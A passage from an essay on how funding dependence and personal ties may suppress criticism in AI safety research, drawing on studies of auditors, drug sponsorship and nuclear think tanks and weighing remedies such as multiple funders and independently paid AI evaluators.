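The first part of the alleged pattern is well supported. Grant-funded groups criticise AI companies in detail and under their own names, and the companies often respond. Most of this criticism is about execution.

There is also evidence, though weaker, that people criticise funders less. Of the four critics of funders in the table, one hid their name, one had already lost access to grants and one led a group that was running out of money. The fourth, Transformer, was in none of these positions, but it wrote about the field in general and did not argue that Coefficient's strategy was wrong. None of the four was a research group that attacked its main funder's strategy while it still had a grant to lose. Such groups may exist among the hundreds of dissenting grantees Muehlhauser described.

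The claim that shared assumptions get the least criticism looks wrong, because Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both deny that anyone has an adequate plan, and Hendrycks attacks a favourite research agenda by name. Published tests of core strategies seem scarcer than disagreement with them. To test Anthropic's race to the top, for example, someone could list the safety practices it adopted first, check which competitors copied them and how soon, and look for signs that those competitors would have adopted them anyway. Calvin and Amodei instead exchanged lists of good and bad actions.

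### Outside peer review

Few people outside the field check this work before publication. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers often publish on preprint servers, their own websites or LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual journals and conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

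They also have reason to publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. METR published its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report 29 days after the date on the version it reviewed. Submitting the review to a conference would have delayed it until well after people had started relying on the model.

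Peer review in computer science isn't reliable either. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many have had ChatGPT do their reviews that one leading conference condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers in general now rely heavily on preprints, so AI safety is only partly unusual in relying on them.

Forum comments can serve some of the same purposes, and faster. LessWrong users quickly identified the narrow scope of the Hugging Face investigation and its reliance on OpenAI's models. But commenters often share the author's training and friends. The more selective AI Alignment Forum requires people to have earned the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. A reviewer from another discipline is more likely to question the premise that safety-focused companies must build frontier AI than someone who joined the field because they accepted it.

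A bigger limitation of peer review here is that reviewers can improve a critique of Coefficient's strategy only if somebody has written one.

### Why missing criticism is hard to interpret

The number of published critiques doesn't show how many grantees kept quiet out of fear. Suppose 100 grantees know enough to criticise their funder's strategy, and two of them do so in a given year. The other 98 might include 38 who had serious doubts but were afraid to publish them, or only one who had doubts but was too busy.

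Lack of time is a serious explanation for why researchers criticise funders less than companies. METR has paid staff to review risk reports, and companies give them documents to work from. A researcher who wants to assess a foundation's strategy may have to do it at weekends, and few foundations publish a detailed, evidenced case for their strategy. METR was able to find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had included its survey results in a report, while the head of CAIP had to search LinkedIn for information. Companies may therefore receive more criticism than funders partly because they disclose more.

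Researchers may also have made the criticism in private. METR and Redwood's private report to OpenAI contained material that the public never saw, and so did the roughly 100-page report that METR gave Anthropic before the November redactions, according to thezvi. Readers know about those omissions because the authors said that the companies had removed material. There would be no such public record if a grantee told a programme officer in conversation that the strategy was failing.

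Fear can also keep researchers from starting critical work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people took on, because they saw little point in spending months on a paper they expected the company to block. He also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Studying rejected drafts would miss most of this effect, because the researchers had already chosen safer subjects.

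## Experiments and studies from other fields

No published experiment appears to have measured whether funding or friendship changes what AI safety researchers say about the organisations they depend on. A foundation could run one with, for example, 60 applicants it considers equally good. It would randomly choose half to receive five years of guaranteed funding, give the rest its usual one-year grants, and compare what the two groups publish about the foundation's strategy. Until someone does this, evidence of cause and effect has to come from other fields.

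Research closer to AI mostly records concerns. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed experts about research on human subjects in AI safety and ethics. They worried that companies with commercial motives were influencing the field, and some doubted that the companies' own studies were rigorous or neutral. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, responded by funding student fellowships at universities. Another suspected that AI safety researchers had some prejudice against academic work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies fund much of the research on their products and also control the data it needs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) raises a similar concern about natural language processing, where researchers increasingly need companies' data and computing power, but its evidence that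 such ties skew findings comes from medicine and nutrition.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative experiment on the effect of who pays took place in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required many of its dirtier factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

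In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which they designed with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, received a package of four changes.

The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said, which was enough to cover the cost of real measurements and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then rechecked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied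 pay to accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other factories to see how auditors behaved under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed about 29 in every 100 readings and had reported a suspicious number just below the limit. With the new package, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100.

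In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. The same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so the result is hard to explain by honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

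The factories with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest factories made most of it. The fall is only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are discounted, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely threatened to close factories that were slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off electricity more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them. An AI evaluator's honest report may likewise achieve little if no regulator, customer or investor responds to it.

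Every factory in the treatment group got the whole package, so nobody can tell how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. For example, an auditor whose work nobody checked could pocket a higher fee and would still have reason to please a factory that could hire someone else next year. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Around a third of factories also filed no audit report in a given year. Two years may be too short to learn whether the engineers would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

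As in the old Gujarat system, Anthropic chooses its evaluator and can decline to invite METR back, but it pays METR no fee. The trial gives some reason to think METR would be freer if Anthropic had no such choice. It can't show how much freer, because it tested assignment together with other changes. There is also no equivalent of the engineers' return visit, because outsiders cannot read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

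We can learn almost nothing about AI safety from the 80% figure. Gujarat's auditors appear to have been inventing numbers, and their reports were so unreliable that the regulator barely looked at them. Nothing comparable has come to light at METR. A consultant whom a foundation hires to evaluate its own grants is more like those auditors. The foundation selects the consultant, pays the fee and may offer more work, and usually nobody else checks the result. Even this comparison is limited, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions within a fortnight, while there may be no clear evidence for years about whether a strategy for surviving superintelligence works.

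### Bias that people don't notice

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that people can favour a client without meaning to. This differs from deliberate lying, such as an auditor writing down a measurement he never took.

In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms judged five cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not by enough to rule out chance.

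The companies were hypothetical, so no one stood to lose a client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The gap might have been wider among less careful people, but the one found here was modest and comes from a single experiment.

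For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Afterwards the advisers estimated what the company was worth. Only the researchers saw these estimates, and they paid a bonus to advisers who came close to $14 million, the value given by a panel of eight professors. Sellers' advisers put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

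The advisers realised that their roles had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these effects would explain about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

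Some advisers got a flat fee, some got a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for future work if the client was pleased. The type of pay didn't significantly affect their private estimates. With only about 19 advisers in each pay group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this doesn't show that money is harmless. But advisers on a flat fee were biased even though they gained nothing when their client did well. This is probably the most relevant laboratory finding for philanthropy, because it suggests that people can lean towards the side they work for even if neither they nor the people paying them profit from a particular conclusion.

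Advisers who hoped for future work were less likely to endorse the client's valuation without changes (17%, compared with about half of the other advisers). But two thirds of the changes they suggested were for the client to demand more. A foundation's grantees might similarly urge it to spend more on a strategy it already favours, which would sound frank while risking very little. However, the groups were small, and haggling over a company is very different from advising a foundation.

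If AI safety researchers have this kind of bias, comparing their confidential views with their published ones will not reveal it, because their private views will have shifted too. The experiment also supports the commenter who told an Anthropic employee that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence of its absence. It does not show whether the employee was biased, or by how much. The advisers had spent the session arguing for a client's side, whereas a researcher with a general grant may never have to argue for her funder.

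Someone could adapt the first experiment to AI safety fairly cheaply. Every participant would read the same strategy paper, and a random half would learn that their main funder had helped to write it. If the effect were as large as the one among the auditors, the experiment would need about 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a lot for a small field, but not impossible.

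### Drug companies and favourable conclusions

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship than any other field. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed research comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, drew on 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

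Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If half of independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The two groups did not appear to differ in how they reported harms. Nineteen of the papers also compared the size of the benefits, but they reported their data too differently to be combined.

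Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random. A company may know a lot about a drug before it pays for a large trial, and may mostly test drugs that are likely to work. Its studies would then have better results even if everyone involved were scrupulous.

This explanation is less convincing for another finding, that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. The rate of agreement was 17% lower than in other studies, with a margin of error from 2% to 30%, though only six papers provided data on it. A better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions, so it would not obviously make them disagree. Lundh and colleagues also judged that the usual checks on a study's quality could not explain the industry bias they found.

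Sponsors can influence a study before anyone writes the conclusion. Medical Xpress (2017) summarises the routes described in a review, which include how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose which results to report and, last, "spin" the conclusions. A reader who looks only for spin could miss a sponsor's influence on a study in which researchers asked a convenient question and answered it honestly.

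Research on conflicts of interest in other fields has had mixed results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites a study of nutrition research in which work funded entirely by industry was seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as work with no industry funding. It also cites a study of medical trials in which lead investigators with personal financial ties to a company were more likely to report positive results. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) examined reviews of existing medical research and could not be sure whether conflicts of interest were associated with the reviews' results. They still advised readers to be sceptical of the conclusions of reviews with such conflicts.

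Unlike a drug company, a foundation usually makes no money from a favourable result. But its staff, even if they want the truth, may have spent ten years recommending a strategy to donors, hiring people who believe in it and defending it in public. This history could bias a paper in the same direction as a profit motive would, but the medical figures don't measure how strongly, so they don't show that a grantee is 34% more likely to approve of her funder's plan.

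The figures are more relevant where an AI company pays for research that could help sell its products. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is the closest example, though Epoch was building a benchmark rather than running a trial.

The finding about conclusions may still be useful to people who read AI safety papers. It is easier to be generous when interpreting a result than when recording one, and much writing on AI strategy has no measured result to interpret. For example, a reader who suspected bias in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could check whether METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk was low justify that conclusion.

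### Nuclear weapons analysts

Like AI safety researchers, experts on nuclear weapons assess plans for avoiding a catastrophe. Nobody can test these plans by experiment, and in both fields a limited number of funders pay for much of the analysis. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined whether funding restricts what these experts say.

The survey began with 53 of the world's highest-ranked think tanks on foreign policy and defence, then excluded seven that disclosed too little about their donors and one that worked on corruption. According to the survey, all 45 others took money from companies that help to make or maintain nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. The survey's percentages don't quite match this, since 58% for companies, 91% for governments and 56% for both account for only about 93% of the think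 tanks, but the overlap is plainly very large. Several donations were small, and many think tanks did not publish the amounts, so the survey can't show how dependent each one was.

Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine were current or former think tank analysts. The other four had managed grants for a foundation, a defence contractor and two governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

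All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and all of them thought self-censorship was a problem in their field. One was asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, and answered "all the time". Most described adjusting their language or avoiding certain subjects, rather than reaching conclusions they thought were false.

The interviews with grant managers are more unusual, because funders rarely describe how they influence recipients. The contractor's manager hoped that grants would make recipients think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former manager at a foreign ministry said that the main deterrent was being able to deny people future funding. At least two of these funders were therefore using money to discourage criticism, whereas grantees often only guess at what funders want.

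The analysts reported direct censorship less often. One said that a director had cancelled a whole research project under pressure from its main funder. Another had worked at a think tank that closed after a government withdrew its grant, and was sure the government had done so because the group criticised nuclear deterrence. Outsiders can't check these allegations because the sources are anonymous and the organisations unnamed, but they are more specific than most of the testimony from AI safety.

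Egeland and Pelopidas think the largest influence is what they call perspective filtering, a combination of agenda-setting and a selection effect, rather than censorship or self-censorship. Donors fund research on some questions and not others, and people with agreeable views are more likely to get hired and stay. An analyst who supports nuclear deterrence may therefore be sincere. One interviewee said that all the funders on their topic held broadly the same view, and that there was no funding for work that questioned deterrence.

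The interviewees disagreed about whether having several donors helps. One thought it gave analysts more freedom. Another said the donors' conflicting interests forced analysts to weaken their arguments until everyone could accept them. Both could be right, since extra donors can replace lost money but can also raise more objections. A third analyst, whose think tank was closely tied to its main funder, found it reassuring that the funder could not easily withdraw the money. In AI safety too, the length and security of a grant may matter as much as the number of funders.

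Thirteen interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through other interviewees, and they say the sample was not meant to be representative. They did not interview a comparison group at organisations that refuse such donations, so some of the caution they found could come from office politics or a wish to be taken seriously by officials. They claim only that their evidence makes the theory plausible. They also have an interest of their own, because the research programme that Pelopidas founded refuses money from nuclear weapons stakeholders. No formal reply to the article appears to have been published, and nobody seems to have repeated the interviews with a larger sample.

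The study often applies better to company-linked money in AI than to Coefficient's. The nuclear funders it covers were mostly governments and contractors with a stake in keeping the weapons, so they are more like an AI company or a foundation that owns a large part of one. A contractor that gives money hoping its grantees will stay silent is very different from the funder Muehlhauser described, who wanted grantees to criticise AI companies more often. If he described Open Philanthropy accurately, its grantees had less to fear than the analysts in the study did.

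Perspective filtering does not require a funder to want silence, so it could easily occur in AI safety. But Egeland and Pelopidas had the least direct evidence for this influence, because nobody knows what nuclear analysts would have written if other people had funded them.

The nuclear field also shows how quickly the balance between funders can change. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations that supported nuclear policy work, announced that it would stop. Egeland and Pelopidas expected its departure to increase the relative influence of arms companies and governments. In AI safety, donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic or OpenAI could gain influence in the same way if Good Ventures left, even without giving more.

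### Friends, colleagues and rival schools

Moore and colleagues tried to test the effect of personal ties in a third experiment, with another 112 people. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. All the advisers received the same flat fee. Their private estimates again favoured the side they worked for, but getting acquainted made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their client seemed slightly less biased than the rest, though this could easily have been chance. The experiment is very weak evidence about AI safety, where the relevant ties include marriages and ten-year friendships.

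Peer review provides evidence about ties that took longer to form. In *The sociology of scientific validity*, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2018) studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE, which tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is sound. The researchers measured how many steps of co-authorship separated each reviewer from the authors. On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were.

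Teplitskiy and colleagues think closer reviewers were kinder because scientists in the same part of the network share ideas about what good work looks like. Friendship may not be the main cause, since distant reviewers were kinder than very distant ones even though neither group was likely to know the authors or gain anything by helping them. The journal did not assign reviewers at random, so papers with closer reviewers may also have differed in other ways.

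If the same thing happens in AI safety, a foundation could exclude every friend and former colleague of an applicant from its decision and still favour people who share its staff's assumptions. Some apparent favouritism would also be sincere agreement. People trained in the same circles would probably judge each other's strategies more kindly than outsiders would. The size of the effect could be quite different, because the soundness of a neuroscience experiment is much easier to judge than that of a strategy for advanced AI.

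Closeness to the work being judged also has advantages. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. She found that reviewers were biased in favour of projects in their own area, but were also better at telling which of those projects were good. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A rule that excluded everyone with an interest in the subject might therefore have led to worse grant decisions.

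Li's finding is evidence against the view that ties can only do harm. A grantmaker who has worked on alignment for years will probably spot a hopeless proposal faster than an outsider would. But Li measured intellectual closeness, not personal closeness, and being married to an applicant doesn't give a reviewer the same knowledge. She could also judge the reviewers' choices by what the applicants later published. Nobody can yet judge AI safety strategies by their results, and publications and citations would be a poor substitute, since other people in the same circles would write and cite most of the papers. Closeness probably brings both information and bias in AI safety too, but we can't infer from Li's result which is larger there.

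Leading scientists may discourage competition without doing anything to prevent it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had survived. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with them published about 8% more, and an unusually large share of the new papers became highly cited. The newcomers also drew on different earlier research.

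When they died, few of the scientists had enough control over grants or journals to block outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a field's leader during the leader's lifetime, especially where the leader's collaborators were close-knit. The study is a natural experiment rather than a randomised one, but the timing of an early death is unlikely to depend on whether outsiders were about to enter the field.

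AI safety has prominent founders and close-knit groups of collaborators, so people with different ideas may be staying out of this field too. If so, surveys of current researchers would miss them. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers by newcomers, not criticism of the leader, and many of those papers may not have involved any disagreement. Life scientists could also apply to the same public funders after a leader's death as before it. When a dominant philanthropic funder leaves an area of AI safety, newcomers may find no one able to fund their ideas, even if no one objects to them.

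## Remedies and what is known about them

The obvious remedy for dependence on one large funder is to find a second one. Other proposals would give critics dedicated funding, stop companies from choosing who evaluates them, or make criticism safer and better rewarded. Hardly anyone has tested these ideas in AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from schemes that were not designed as experiments.

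### A second Coefficient Giving

Jack Lewars, the donor adviser who heard nonprofits ask what Coefficient would think, argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice that size. Total grants would be the same, but a group that lost one funder could apply to the other.

He thinks no other funder could currently supply most of the budget for many of Coefficient's grantees if Coefficient left. A second funder of its size would also weaken Coefficient's influence over the agenda, because if one funder found a question dull, a researcher could take it to the other.

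Lewars also makes a practical argument unrelated to criticism. GiveWell and Coefficient together directed about $1.4 billion in 2025. He doubts that a large organisation can more than double its grants in a year, so the two might direct $2.8 billion in 2026, and the money from AI shares could far exceed that. If new donors gave it all to these two organisations, much of it could go unspent for years.

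Lewars acknowledges that new foundations would hire experienced grantmakers away from the old ones, make worse grants at first, and sometimes fund the same project twice by accident. They might also recruit people with the same views from the same small pool, in which case a second opinion would add little. Lewars replies that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That answer suits global health better than AI safety, where a grantmaker must be able to judge whether a technical proposal makes sense. Government science agencies and university departments might be better places to recruit from.

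### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also makes it easier to find money for a harmful project. If each funder can pay for a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead, however doubtful the others are. Philosophers call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a group wants to publish a method that would make dangerous AI easier to build. Each funder who studies the proposal has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. The project's chance of getting money is 10% with one funder, 19% with two, 41% with five, and 79% with fifteen, although none of the funders has become more careless.

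Lewars takes the objection seriously, but he thinks it is a reason to prefer a handful of large funders to hundreds, not to have only one. He expects fewer than fifteen of comparable size, and he says that funders who share their assessments hardly act unilaterally. A lone funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. In the example, five funders could agree that none of them will fund a risky project unless at least two favour it. The harmful project would then get money only 8% of the time, slightly less often than with a single funder.

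But the same agreement would hurt critics. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of wanting to support a sound critique of the field's main strategy. A critic who can apply to five independent funders then has an 83% chance of getting paid, but only a 47% chance if two of them must agree. Funders could avoid this by applying the rule only to projects that might do irreversible damage. A bad critique rarely does such damage, because other people can answer it. Funders who share opinions should write down their own judgements beforehand, or the first refusals may start an information cascade like the one in Zollman's marble example.

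### Wealth from AI shares

Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation are among the few donors who could give as much as Good Ventures. Their money could free researchers from depending on Coefficient, but the researchers' income would then depend on the financial success of the companies they study.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar objection about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He mapped the members' funders and their staff's past jobs. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities support the evaluators, and that staff move freely between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity built on oil money supported the groups that inspected them. He judges these ties by the test in METR's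 own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the work materially less.

Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust matters as well as actual influence. That is a fair point about evaluators, whose reports are of little use if nobody believes them. But the links on his map differ greatly in strength. One of his examples is a METR board member who used to advise Transluce, another evaluator. This tie might make the two groups less critical of each other, but it gives no AI company power over either.

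Moving shares into a charity removes the donor's personal gain, but the charity still has an interest in the share price. If a new foundation held $10 billion of Anthropic shares, a report that lowered the price by 2% would cost it $200 million in future grants. Its staff could be honest and still dread such a report. The foundation could largely solve this by selling the shares and buying a broad index fund. A donor could go further and give the money outright to a fund whose board he does not appoint.

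Even a donor who kept all his shares in an AI company could be useful to some critics. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless may be able to say so safely while taking money from Anthropic's founders, and the OpenAI Foundation might consider funding a critic of Anthropic. Neither source looks promising for someone who thinks no company should be building frontier AI.

### Money that nobody can withdraw

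A critic with several funders still has to apply for renewals. An endowment would remove that need. A $25 million trust that paid out 4% a year would provide $1 million annually, enough for perhaps five researchers. The one-time donation would equal 2.5% of what Coefficient expected to grant in 2026.

The drawback is that it would be hard to stop paying a group whose work turned out to be poor. A compromise would be a single seven-year grant, paid in advance and never renewable. The researcher would not have to worry about renewal, but she would eventually need another job and might soften her criticism as the grant ran out. Both arrangements mainly address self-censorship and do much less about the selection effect if the donor picks researchers who already agree with him.

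No fund seems to exist specifically to test the strategies of AI safety funders, and the nearest schemes pay for other work. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists, including Tallinn, to start the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for technical research, and Anthropic was among its backers. Both schemes can pay people whom Coefficient has rejected, but a critic who wants to avoid company money could not use either.

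Foundations outside the field have more money. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, which commits $500 million over five years to work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Grantmakers from these foundations are less likely to have learned about AI from Coefficient's friends, but they may reject good proposals because they think catastrophic risk is a distraction. The foundations may also stop funding work on AI. MacArthur has already left nuclear policy, a departure that worried Egeland and Pelopidas.

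Governments can fund critics without worrying about embarrassing a private foundation. But they may object to criticism of their own policies, and some of the nuclear analysts' most worrying stories concerned government grants. A national research council that judges proposals by peer review is probably a safer source of funding than a ministry, and a critic of one country's AI policy might be safer still with a grant from another country.

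### Choosing critics without buying disagreement

If Coefficient's staff chose who received money from a fund for critics, the selection effect would return. A panel from other fields would have different blind spots, but might not be able to tell a serious objection from one that researchers answered ten years ago. Insiders could check the proposals for factual mistakes and leave the decisions to the outsiders. The fund could then draw lots among the proposals that passed. Some research funders, including the British Academy, already do this with proposals their reviewers consider good enough. A lottery stops grantmakers' preferences from deciding among the finalists, but it doesn't help people who never apply.

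The bigger danger is that the fund would pay for disagreement itself. A researcher who knows that the fund wants critics has a reason to exaggerate her criticism, much as a grantee who depends on a funder has a reason to soften it. To avoid this, the fund could pay for a test and promise the full fee whatever the result. For example, an applicant who proposed to test Anthropic's "race to the top" would publish her criteria, including what would count in the strategy's favour, before looking at the data.

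The fund could also hire a believer in the strategy and a sceptic to design the test together. If the believer agreed in advance which result would count against the strategy, he would find it harder to explain that result away afterwards. This would not work for some strategies, because they have no measurable result to agree on. The fund should publish reports that support a strategy as readily as those that criticise it, or readers will reasonably discount everything it pays for.

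### Anthropic, Accenture and who pays the evaluator

Evaluators of AI companies have a different problem, because the company often chooses them and sometimes pays them. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will assess Claude models and try to break their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

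Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June. Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering that its own arrangement is not the right one, but the admission doesn't make Accenture any more independent.

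Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damning report could therefore annoy a supplier whose product Accenture's staff use every day, and might also make Accenture's clients question why the firm relies on it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. On the day of the Accenture announcement, the Forum published more specific conditions for embedded evaluators in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The Forum asks that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluator, that company and evaluator have no "other significant commercial business", and that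 no payment or reward depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

If Accenture's use of Claude Code counts as significant business, the arrangement fails the condition on commercial ties, though it may meet the other two. Unlike a small nonprofit, Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic's money. Even if the whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But the managers who run the evaluation may depend on this contract far more than the firm as a whole does.

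In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the Enron accounting scandal to show that an evaluator's size does not guarantee its independence. Arthur Andersen, a giant accounting firm, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

### Pooled payment and assigned evaluators

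Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate that a top company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's promised investment with Accenture averages four times the top of that range, although it covers building capacity as well as doing assessments. So cost alone doesn't seem a good reason for Anthropic to reject the proposal.

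Under this scheme an assessor would not lose a fee by offending one company, but might still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole. The companies could threaten to stop contributing, and the suggested source of the first money is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The proposed safeguards are independent management, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Assessors would also move to another company after a set period, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they assess. This would be expensive when few people understand the systems, since a new team would spend months learning what the old one knew.

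Tlaie worked at SaferAI when he wrote this, and a group like SaferAI might benefit from such a fund. The proposal would need to be sound even if an economist with no stake in it had written it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse, overseen by the US government, that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work or avoid a strict one. The Gujarat pollution trial gives this part of the plan some support, though it tested random assignment only together with other changes.

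A company that dislikes the clearinghouse could decline to join, or leave after a bad report. Congress could fix that by making audits compulsory. Political control is another concern. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. Having government supervise private auditors, rather than carry out the audits itself, is meant to protect expert judgement. An administration that wanted friendly audits could still try to influence the accreditation rules.

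Random assignment needs several auditors who can do the same job. Even with three, each would get about a third of the work however harsh its reports were, so the incentive to please a company would disappear. The scheme would work less well for specialised jobs, because if only SecureBio can assess a biological risk properly, the clearinghouse has nobody else to assign.

Pooled payment would not settle who controls an evaluator's report. Company contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence in September, but Reuters later reported that they wanted control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of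 reports.

Negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who can work for only one company has more to lose by offending it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before. Evaluators would then have the least freedom when they are new to the company and most need its goodwill.

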